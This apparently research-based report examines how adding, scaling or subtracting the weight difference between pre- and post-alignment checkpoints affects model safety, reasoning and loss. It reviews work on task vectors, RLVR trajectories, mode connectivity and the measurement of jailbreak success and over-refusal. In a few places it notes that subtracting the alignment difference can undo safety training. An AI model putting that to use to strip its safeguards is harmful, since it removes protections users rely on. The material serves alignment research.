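# Pushing model weights past the aligned checkpoint: what happens to safety behaviour

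## Weights, alignment training and the line through two checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer of the network transforms its input. Training sets these numbers. The first and longer phase, pretraining, trains the network to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Developers then use alignment training to make it follow instructions, give answers people find useful and refuse to help with serious harm. Alignment training generally changes only the weights and not the design of the network, so anyone with copies from before and after can subtract the earlier weights from the later ones to get a list of changes, one per weight. A few lines of code can then add those changes a second time, add half of them or take them away. Researchers have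 used this arithmetic to strengthen safety training and to undo it. They can also use it to find out what alignment training put into the weights.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. The starting checkpoint, θ0, comes just before the alignment training being studied, and the aligned checkpoint, θ1, comes at the end of it. Alignment training usually has several stages, so experiments differ in which checkpoint they use as θ0.

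### The stages of alignment training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first and trains the model to imitate good answers. Someone has to write or generate these answers for a collection of prompts. Developers then adjust the weights to make the model more likely to give such answers.

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and preference training exploits this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks one. From many such choices a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring one answer grows with the gap between the two scores. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model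 scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so as to maximise

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ SFT model)

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets how heavily training penalises this change. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, for which the reward model's scores mean little. The penalty applies to the probabilities of answers rather than to the weights, so it limits the size of the weight change only indirectly.

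Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, has the same objective but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For any reward, the best model under this objective gives each answer the SFT model's probability, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. Rearranging this formula expresses the reward in terms of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the SFT model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Training then reduces to a classification problem in which each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

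Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Harmlessness is hard to check this way, and developers mostly use RLVR for mathematics, code and precise instructions, but it can still affect safety. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists among its side effects a weaker tendency to abstain from answering. It also lists a larger safety and privacy surface, because the models write out longer reasoning. Any of these methods can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns two thin matrices for each large weight matrix it adapts. The product of the two is the weight change.

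Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually complete record of how the stages fit together. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the team released the checkpoint from the end of every stage. Its 7-billion-weight "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Its score on the team's safety tests was 65.8 after SFT, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after RLVR. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples dealt with safety, as did about 12,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts. The RLVR prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category, yet the score rose 3.0 points in that stage, compared with 1.9 in DPO. The gain is small, but the name of a training stage still seems to be a poor guide to what its weight change contains. Olmo 3's reinforcement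 learning also had no KL penalty to hold the model close to its starting point, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

### The weight difference

Subtracting the starting checkpoint from the aligned one gives the weight difference:

Δθ = θ1 − θ0

Adding some multiple of it to the starting checkpoint gives a new set of weights:

θ(λ) = θ0 + λΔθ

The number λ is the scale factor. The formula gives the starting checkpoint at λ = 0 and the aligned checkpoint at λ = 1. As λ varies, θ(λ) traces a straight line through the two checkpoints, in a space with one dimension per model weight.

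Suppose training moves one weight from 2.00 to 2.10, a change of 0.10. Setting λ = 0.5 applies half the change and gives 2.05. Setting λ = 1.5 applies one and a half times the change and gives 2.15, which is past the trained value. Setting λ = −1 applies the full change in the opposite direction and gives 1.90. If another weight in the same model moved from −0.40 to −0.43, λ = 1.5 would take it to −0.445. The same λ scales every weight's change, so the changes stay in proportion to each other.

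Choosing λ between 0 and 1 is called interpolation, and choosing it above 1 or below 0 is called extrapolation. Extrapolating past the aligned checkpoint is sometimes harmless or even useful, so this report uses "overshoot" only for a λ above 1 that is large enough to make behaviour worse. Only the two checkpoints are certain to be models that training produced. Every other point on the line is calculated from those two, and learning how it behaves requires loading the weights and testing them.

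The arithmetic needs both checkpoints, which has limited the models researchers can study. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, wanted to use the best-known open models of the time but could not, because the developers of LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen had released the final versions without the SFT checkpoints behind them. Access has since improved a little. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus stage by stage, using their published intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders have neither checkpoint for the strongest commercial models.

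### Task arithmetic

The practice of adding and negating such differences goes back to Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a task, subtracted the pretrained weights from the result and called the difference a task vector. Adding the vectors of two image-classification tasks to one model made it do well at both. Negating a vector, or subtracting it from the pretrained model, made the model worse at that task and left its other abilities mostly unchanged.

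One of their negation experiments concerned toxic text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic internet comments, which raised the share of its output that an automatic classifier marked as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered that model's share from 4.8% to 0.8%. To see whether the edit had damaged the model, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations at each step, so lower is better. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the drop in toxicity was not something any change to the weights would have produced. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the more obvious remedy, reduced toxic output only to 1.8% and raised perplexity more.

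The result on GPT-2, a small and old model, does not necessarily carry over to other models. When *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeated the exercise on Llama-2-7B, plain negation could not remove toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge. According to the paper, this happens because the toxic vector shares components with the vectors of unrelated tasks, and subtracting it removes some of those components too.

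In the toxicity experiment, fine-tuning taught the model bad behaviour, and subtracting the weight difference removed it. Alignment training teaches safe behaviour instead, so adding the difference should make a model safer and subtracting it should make the model less safe. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, obtained such a difference by training Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The model gave the safe answer the higher probability in 53% of pairs at λ = 0, which is close to chance, and in 93% at λ = 1.

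### Converting the notations

Papers on this subject use the same few letters for different things, especially α. Model extrapolation, which Zheng and colleagues proposed as a way to raise preference scores without further training, measures α from the aligned checkpoint, writing the result as θ1 + αΔθ. Their α = 0.5 is therefore λ = 1.5, and the range they searched, from 0.1 to 0.5, runs from λ = 1.1 to λ = 1.5. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, start from the pretrained model and write negation as θ0 − αΔθ. Their α = 0.5 means λ = −0.5, which is on the opposite side of the starting checkpoint from λ = 1.5.

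*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces low-rank extrapolation, which scales up only part of the difference between the two checkpoints, to help safety survive later fine-tuning. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the change in each matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered from strongest to weakest. The low-rank part is the sum of the first few components (six in the main experiment). Low-rank extrapolation keeps the whole difference and adds α times the low-rank part. With α = 1.25, the strongest components end up at λ = 2.25 and the others stay at λ = 1.

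Suppose that, for the weight that went from 2.00 to 2.10, 0.06 of the change belongs to the strongest components and 0.04 to the rest. Low-rank extrapolation with α = 1.25 multiplies only the 0.06 by 2.25, which gives 2.00 + 2.25 × 0.06 + 0.04 = 2.175. Scaling the whole change by λ = 2.25 would give 2.225. Perin and colleagues' model therefore lies off the line through the two checkpoints, and its factor of 2.25 is not comparable with a λ of 2.25 in ordinary extrapolation.

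| Source | Formula | Position on the line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues, addition | θ0 + λΔθ | λ | 0.5 → λ = 0.5 |
| Ilharco and colleagues, negation | θ0 + λ(−Δθ) | −λ | 0.5 → λ = −0.5 |
| Shahriar and colleagues | θ0 + λΔθ | λ | −0.7 → λ = −0.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues | θ1 + αΔθ | 1 + α | 0.5 → λ = 1.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues, negation | θ0 − αΔθ | −α | 0.5 → λ = −0.5 |
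| Perin and colleagues | θ1 + α × (low-rank part of Δθ) | 1 + α for the low-rank part, 1 for the rest | 1.25 → 2.25 and 1 |

The starting checkpoints differ too. Zheng and colleagues use an SFT model as θ0, whereas Perin and colleagues start from the pretrained Llama-2-7B and apply DPO directly. The same value of λ in two papers can therefore correspond to quite different amounts of training.

### Measuring safety

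The commonest measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing:

ASR = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests asked

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, so a lower rate is safer. Another language model now usually judges what counts as an answer. Perin and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests, had GPT-4o mini rate every response from 1 to 5, and counted only the 5s towards ASR.

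The choice of scorer can affect the measured attack success rate (ASR) more than the choice of model does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an attack that put 50 harmful requests to each of three models in languages with little training data. A scorer that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success gave an ASR of 96.0%. A stricter scorer, which also considers the quality of the answer, gave 2.7%. Many of the responses counted as successes did not answer the request. In a sample of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Judge models also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for the judge's false positives.

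A model can also reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones for comparison, and it attributes over-refusal to models reacting to single words. A typical example, from the test suite *aiXamine* (2025), is the question of how to kill a Python process, where "kill" only means stopping a program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) counts partial refusals separately from full ones. Over-refusal is a concern at λ above 1 because amplifying the training that taught refusal might increase refusals of every kind.

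The remaining check is general ability, measured by perplexity or by scores on mathematics, knowledge and helpfulness tests. It is needed because a model that outputs gibberish also has a low ASR, since gibberish contains no usable instructions. Ilharco and colleagues saw the same effect with toxicity. One of their comparison methods fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the toxic comments in reverse, pushing the weights towards higher error. The share of toxic output dropped to 0.0%, so on toxicity alone this method looked better than negation, which reached 0.8%. But its perplexity was above 10 billion, and the model had stopped producing language.

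A scorer that searches for refusal phrases makes the opposite error, counting nonsense as a successful attack because it contains no refusals. A broken model can therefore look perfectly safe or completely unsafe depending on the scorer. This is a particular problem for experiments along the line, because the character of the output may change as λ grows, and the judge's error rate may change with it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems are equally safe, but one judge makes different errors on each and yields expected ASRs of 46% and 60%. A gap of that size between two values of λ could come entirely from the judge.

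## Does training move the weights in a straight line?

Training moves the weights from θ0 to θ1 in hundreds or thousands of small steps, but the line through θ0 and θ1 depends only on those two points. If training followed a straight path, the model at λ = 1.5 should resemble the one that 50% more training would have produced. If the path was curved, λ = 1.5 may give weights that no amount of further training would have reached.

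### Three meanings of "linear"

Training can be called "linear" in three senses, any of which can be true without the others. The first is that the weights move in a straight line. The second is that the total change in the weights has low rank, so a few components of its singular value decomposition account for most of it. The third is that behaviour changes in proportion to λ, so half the weight difference has half the effect.

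Training can move the weights in a straight line even when the total change is not low-rank. For example, a layer might have only four weights, arranged in a 2 × 2 matrix and all starting at zero. Training raises the top-left and bottom-right weights to 0.10 and leaves the other two at zero. This change has rank two, the highest possible for a matrix of this size. If both weights rise by 0.01 in each of ten steps, the path is straight. If the top-left weight rises only in the first five steps and the bottom-right weight only in the last five, the path has a right-angled bend. Both paths produce the same weight difference, so the line through the starting and final weights is also the same.

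If only the top-left weight is different at the end of training, the overall change has rank one. The bottom-right weight could still have risen to 0.05 halfway through and fallen back to zero, so a low-rank change does not guarantee a straight path.

Behaviour depends on how the network uses the weights. If its output is the sum of the two weights, the output at λ = 0.5 is half the output at λ = 1, whatever the path and the rank. If it refuses requests only when the top-left weight is above 0.08, it refuses none until λ passes 0.8 and all of them after that, even if the path is straight and the change has rank one.

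### How straight the path is

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints saved during RLVR to fit a straight line to each weight's value against the training step. They then calculated R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means the weight moved in one direction at constant speed. They left out weights that never changed.

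The 12 RLVR runs covered models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families. They used three related algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE++ and GSPO) that sample answers and make the better-than-average ones more likely. The median R² for weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, and in every run at least 70% of weights had an R² above 0.7.

The model's outputs also changed roughly linearly. Wang and colleagues had the starting model write solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, then recorded the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token (a word or piece of a word) in those solutions. Straight-line fits to the tokens' log-probabilities had a median R² between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, and the tokens whose log-probabilities changed most tended to change most linearly.

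An R² of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard, though. A weight whose distance from its starting value grows with the square root of the number of steps has an R² of 0.96, even though it covers half the distance in the first quarter of training. *PRISM* (2026) documents a similar slowdown in two other model families, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H. Over 960 steps of reinforcement learning, most of the weight change came in the first 200 to 400. The weights may keep moving in roughly the same direction as they slow down, in which case an extrapolation that assumes constant speed will overshoot.

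The weights followed a much less linear path during SFT, with a median R² of 0.43. Wang and colleagues describe this as a comparison on the same base model, but their table of runs lists a different model for SFT, with different data and a learning rate of 0.001 instead of the usual 0.000001. These differences may explain some of the contrast.

### Why noisy training might produce a steady drift

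Wang and colleagues attribute the straight path of the weights in RLVR to its very noisy training signal. GRPO rewards or penalises a whole answer according to its final result, so it penalises a correct step of reasoning if a later slip ruins the answer, and rewards a mistaken step if the model recovers. Over many answers these errors largely cancel, leaving a push towards patterns that many successful answers share. Because this push hardly changes, the weights drift steadily in one direction.

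They derive a version of this for a simplified form of GRPO. The derivation assumes that the model stays close to its starting weights, so that the gradient of each answer's log-probability (the direction in weight space that raises it fastest) stays nearly constant. The overall gradient is then approximately

√(p / (1 − p)) × v

where p is the share of answers that are correct and v is the average gradient of the correct answers at the start of training. The direction v does not change. The factor in front of it goes from 0.5 at p = 0.2 to 2 at p = 0.8, so the speed can still vary fourfold. The possible error in the approximation grows with distance from the starting weights, which makes the argument weakest where extrapolation goes furthest.

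Wang and colleagues tested some simpler explanations for the straight path, and the results did not support them. R² stayed high when they raised the learning rate tenfold. The AdamW optimiser averages recent updates, which could have smoothed the path, but R² also stayed high when they replaced it with a plainer optimiser. The same was true in a model that had not gone through SFT beforehand.

The direct test of the noise explanation would have been to make RLVR less noisy, but that was too expensive, so the researchers made SFT noisier instead by randomly flipping the sign of the training loss on some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell as they added more noise. Noise does seem to straighten the path, but adding it closed only about half the gap between SFT and the least linear RLVR run, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

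### Predicting later checkpoints from early ones

If the path is straight and steady, researchers should be able to skip part of training by extrapolating from early checkpoints. Wang and colleagues used the checkpoints from steps 0 and 300 to predict the weights at later steps. Their method matches the formula for θ(λ) with the step-300 checkpoint as θ1, so step 900 corresponds to λ = 3. The extrapolated weights' accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose until about step 900 and then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction, which extrapolation amplifies.

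Wang and colleagues found that returning to real training at intervals helped. When they alternated 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones, accuracy passed 38% after 180 real steps, a level that ordinary training needed 1,100 steps to match. Reaching 40% required equal numbers of real and extrapolated steps, and the speedup was smaller, about 1.6-fold. The weights stopped moving linearly near entropy collapse, a late stage of training at which a model's answers lose most of their variety. The paper leaves open whether the collapse causes the path to bend or the bend comes first.

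*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the direction from many checkpoints instead of two. Its method, RELEX, flattens the changes to one weight matrix at each training step into a row, stacks the rows, and finds the one direction that best accounts for all of them. It then measures each step's progress along that direction as a single number, fits a straight line to these numbers, and extends the line.

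Wei and colleagues call this a rank-1 trajectory, where "rank-1" describes the path, not the rank of the weight change. The direction is a full matrix and can have any rank, so the result is evidence about how straight the path is. Progress along the direction had an R² above 0.98 for most matrices, much higher than the figures for single weights, partly because this measure ignores movement in any other direction.

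Three Qwen models were trained on mathematics for 500 steps, and RELEX was used to predict the step-500 models from the first 75 or 100 steps (15–20% of the run). The predicted models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% for the fully trained ones. Extrapolating from only two checkpoints gave 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2%.

The predictions were less reliable at later steps. When Wei and colleagues observe 50 steps and extrapolate, all three models score lower at step 1,000 than at step 500, although they describe continued improvement up to step 1,000 in their abstract.

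| Model | Before RLVR | RLVR, step 500 | Steps observed | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| | | | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| | | | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
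| | | | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

With 50 steps observed, the largest model scored far lower than it had before any reinforcement learning. Observing 125 steps fixed this but made the 4-billion-weight model worse. Evidently, the distance that is safe for one model can't be used to predict what is safe for another.

RELEX can match a trained model's score without finding the weights that training would have reached. For the smallest model, the predicted and actual weight changes at step 500 had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, which is an angle of about 70 degrees. The predicted change was also 2.7 times as long as the real one. Yet the two models' MATH scores were within 0.1 points of each other. The real path had moved far from its early direction, but most of that deviation seems to have made little difference to mathematics. Wei and colleagues did not test whether it affected refusals.

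### How much of the change matters

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the rank of the weight change from reinforcement learning. They kept only the strongest component of the change in each weight matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the starting model. On average, the rebuilt models kept 99% of the trained models' reasoning accuracy.

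In a comparison on 500 mathematics problems, the strongest component of the weight change recovered all of the accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning, but only 62% for one trained with DPO and 2.5% for one trained with SFT. The DPO run used mathematics data, so it is weak evidence about training on preferences for harmless answers.

In the reinforcement learning model, the strongest component was only about 19% of the size of the full change, so it had to be multiplied by roughly five to match. The change is therefore not numerically close to rank one, but one component can reproduce the effect on reasoning if it is made several times larger than it was after training.

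Cai and colleagues used this finding in a forecasting method, AlphaRL. It relates the strongest component at early checkpoints to accuracy, then solves for the component that should give the accuracy of a fully trained model. Using the first 40% of training, AlphaRL brought one 8-billion-weight model to an average of 53.3% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for full training. With two other training algorithms, it fell about two points short of full training. The average R² of 0.91 that they report measures how well the component predicts accuracy, not how steadily the component moves during training.

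Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, tested whether the movement is steady and found that it often is not. They fitted straight lines to the strongest component over ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the weight updates, R² was below zero, so the predictions were worse than using the average of the true values. This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' R² of 0.7, because a line can fit known points well and still predict later ones badly. It is also compatible with RELEX, which holds one direction fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues recalculated the strongest component at every checkpoint, so it could rotate.

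Their own method, NExt, trains a small neural network to predict how the component will change over the next 50 steps. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with LoRA for 150 steps, applied one predicted jump, then trained it for 100 more steps. It averaged 24.2% on five mathematics tests, against 24.0% after 400 steps of ordinary training. Two linear methods reached 21.6% and 22.7% with the same 250 training steps. The 100 steps after the jump make it hard to judge how accurate the jump was. Wei and colleagues saw no consistent gain when they replaced the straight line in RELEX with a neural network, so rotation may be a bigger problem than uneven speed.

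If one component reproduces the reasoning gains, the others might be only noise. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested this by replacing the weight change so far with its enlarged strongest component every 10 steps, then continuing training from there. The two models they trained this way earned lower rewards on the training problems than models trained with ordinary GRPO, but did almost as well on test problems. They call this implicit reward overfitting, and argue that the weaker components raise the training reward without making the model much better at the task.

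The weaker components do seem to affect other abilities. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues reduced five finished models to their strongest components. Four of them lost about four points on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The fifth gained 21 points, but its training had included SFT. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker components help to preserve safety and general knowledge. But the same four models also lost about three points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the loss was not specific to safety. SafetyBench also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

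The experiment also removes the weaker components and enlarges the strongest one at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for one of the four models, scored 78.3 on SafetyBench. The RLVR version scored 77.4 and the reduced version 73.2. Since the reduced version scored well below the starting model, the enlarged component seems to cause harm of its own, beyond the loss of anything useful that the others had added. Testing the component at its original size would show how much of the harm comes from the enlargement.

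### From weights to behaviour

Behaviour need not change in proportion to λ, even if the weights or the log-probabilities do. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a request (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of refusing and the chance of answering) rise steadily from −4 to 4. The chance of refusal is then 2% at the start, 12% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint, 88% at three quarters and 98% at the end. Most of the change happens in the middle, and going past the end adds almost nothing.

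The outputs may also stop changing linearly past the end of training. A layer multiplies its input by its weights, and training changes both, so the output includes the product of the two changes. This product grows with the square of the distance. Wang and colleagues found it negligible within the range of training, but relative to the linear part, it is three times as large at λ = 3 as at λ = 1.

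Cai and colleagues saw a limit of this kind when they varied the size of the strongest component. Accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and peaked when the component was about 0.7 times the size of the full change.

### Preference and safety training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics. In one run, Wang and colleagues instead trained a 32-billion-weight model to follow precise instructions, and the median R² was 0.81. They leave open whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a learned reward model, produces similar paths. A search found no measurements of path straightness in safety or preference training.

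There is some reason to expect DPO and SFT to follow less straight paths than reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on a sparse and noisy reward, whereas DPO shows the model which of two answers is better and SFT gives it the answer word by word. Both methods also moved the weights much further in Cai and colleagues' comparison, where the average size of the change was 0.01 for reinforcement learning, 0.79 for DPO and 10.75 for SFT. That distance matters because the derivation of a steady drift holds only near the starting weights. Extrapolation can work without a straight path, and it has raised preference scores even from partly trained models. But without a measurement of the path, there is no basis for treating λ = 1.5 after safety training as equivalent to 50% more safety training.

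## Mode connectivity: what the weights between two checkpoints show

The models on the straight line between θ0 and θ1 may work well even if training took a curved path. Researchers check this by measuring the loss, the error that training reduces, at several values of λ. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative log-probability of the next token, and perplexity is e raised to that number.

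The loss barrier is the height of the worst point on the line above the average of the two ends:

barrier = max L(θ(λ)) for λ from 0 to 1 − ½ [L(θ0) + L(θ1)]

A mode is a set of weights with low loss, and two checkpoints have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. This definition works best when both ends have about the same loss. If the loss falls steadily from 3 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 1, the formula gives a barrier of 1 even though the loss never rises. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) instead measures the rise above a straight line between the two end losses, which gives zero in this example. This version suits alignment training better because the starting checkpoint normally has a higher loss on the alignment data than the aligned one.

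### From curved paths to straight ones

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. Halfway along the straight line between two networks of one design, the test error reached 90%, the same as guessing among the ten classes. But they could connect such pairs by a path with a single bend, along which the error hardly changed. To find this path, they held the two networks fixed and trained the position of the bend, repeatedly measuring the loss at a random point on the path and moving the bend to lower it.

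Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for conditions under which the straight line works too. They partly trained an image classifier, made two copies, and finished training each on the same examples in a different random order. When they made the copies before any training, the error along the line between the finished networks rose to the level of guessing for all but the smallest design. When they made them after 3% of training for ResNet-20, or 20% for the larger ResNet-50, the error rose by less than two percentage points. Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart, so for two of the designs they repeated the test with a full-length training run after the split, and the results were the same.

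Alignment training begins after pretraining, much later than 3%. However, Frankle and colleagues compared two models that share an ancestor, whereas the line from θ0 to θ1 joins a model to its own ancestor. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2022) cites a 2014 result for lines like that, in which Goodfellow and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily from a network's initial weights to its trained ones, without significant peaks.

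### Why a shared starting checkpoint helps

If two sets of weights are close, the network's output is approximately a linear function of the weights between them. *Rewarded soups* (2023) uses this to show that averaging the weights of two nearby models has about the same effect as averaging their outputs. The usual loss for language models is convex in the network's raw outputs, so the averaged outputs have a loss no higher than the average of the two models' losses, which means there is no loss barrier between the models.

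The approximation gets worse as the checkpoints get farther apart. Suppose they are a distance d apart and the second derivative of the loss along the line never falls below −κ. The loss then rises at most κd²/8 above the straight line between its end values, so halving d cuts the highest possible barrier to a quarter. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint tend to be close together, which is the reason *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives for their stronger connectivity.

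Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning DistilGPT-2, a small language model, barely changed its weights. They also pretrained a second model with the same design from scratch on other text, and its weights were very different from DistilGPT-2's. When they interpolated between the two pretrained models, every intermediate model failed at basic language tasks.

### Matching the units of separate networks

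Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, networks A and B each have two units. Each unit multiplies the input x by an incoming weight, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and then multiplies it by an outgoing weight. The network outputs the sum of the two units. In A, both weights of the first unit are 1 and both weights of the second are −1, so the output is x for every input. B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also outputs x. But averaging A and B sets all four weights to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

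Reordering B's units to match A's before averaging solves the problem, though with larger networks the best match is only approximate. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that earlier studies had to make one image classifier 32 times as wide as normal for reordering to work, and that networks that are wide enough can connect without it.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow more such rearrangements. Each layer contains several attention heads, which select information from earlier tokens, and the heads can swap places. Inside a head, a change to one matrix can cancel a change to another. The coordinates in which layers pass information to each other can also be rotated, as long as every layer uses the same rotation. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, first match the heads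 and units, then train the rotations and other continuous changes to lower the loss of the interpolated models. They transform both models without changing what either computes.

They tried this on pairs of separately trained models, including Pythia models trained on a text collection and on a version of it without duplicates. Perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, was as follows:

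| Model | The two ends | Worst point, unmatched | Worst point, matched | Barrier, unmatched | Barrier, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 71 and 64 | 36,100 | 82 | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 18 and 18 | 1,760 | 22 | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13 and 13 | 558 | 16 | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 11 and 11 | 36,400 | 52 | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Matching removed most of the barrier in every case, but size alone doesn't explain how much remains. OLMo-7B is about as large as the biggest Pythia model but has a far higher barrier. Li and Shen suggest that differences in data, initial weights or training may be responsible.

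The barriers may also be low partly because Li and Shen used WikiText both to train the transformations and to measure the barriers. After matching, the 6.9-billion-weight model at λ = 0.1 had a perplexity of 9.7, well below both ends, so the procedure seems to have fitted the intermediate models to this kind of text as well as lining up their units. On other tests, the matched and interpolated Pythia-1B models did much worse than the original, scoring 64% rather than 84% on a set of science questions and 56% rather than 71% on a two-choice test of physical common sense.

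An aligned checkpoint's units shouldn't need matching to those of its starting checkpoint, because they began in the same positions with the same functions, and alignment training usually changes them only slightly.

### Language models between two checkpoints

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large once on positive film reviews and once on negative ones, then interpolated between the two models' weights. Perplexity stayed stable along the whole line, while the text became steadily more positive. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, obtained similar results with T5. When they fine-tuned copies on the same task with the data in a different order, performance did not drop at the weights between them. The exception was adapter tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small added modules. Performance fell sharply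 between two adapter-tuned models if their modules started from different random values.

Qin and colleagues also interpolated between models trained on different datasets for the same task, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Along the line from the first model to the second, performance on the first dataset fell almost steadily while performance on the second rose. Models along such a line can therefore remain usable while losing an ability, and a good score on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

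Behaviour can also change abruptly partway between two checkpoints. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, interpolated between two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly (λ = 0) and one that writes out long reasoning first (λ = 1). Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks changed gradually, from 78.4% at λ = 0 to 81.0% at 0.3, 85.3% at 0.5, 89.9% at 0.7 and 88.2% at 1. The share of answers with long reasoning rose much more sharply, from zero at λ = 0.3 to 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, which could not have been seen from accuracy alone.

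Yang and colleagues attribute the smooth results to linear mode connectivity, citing a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models' weights in every layer. This similarity makes connectivity more likely, but only measuring models interpolated between the two can establish it.

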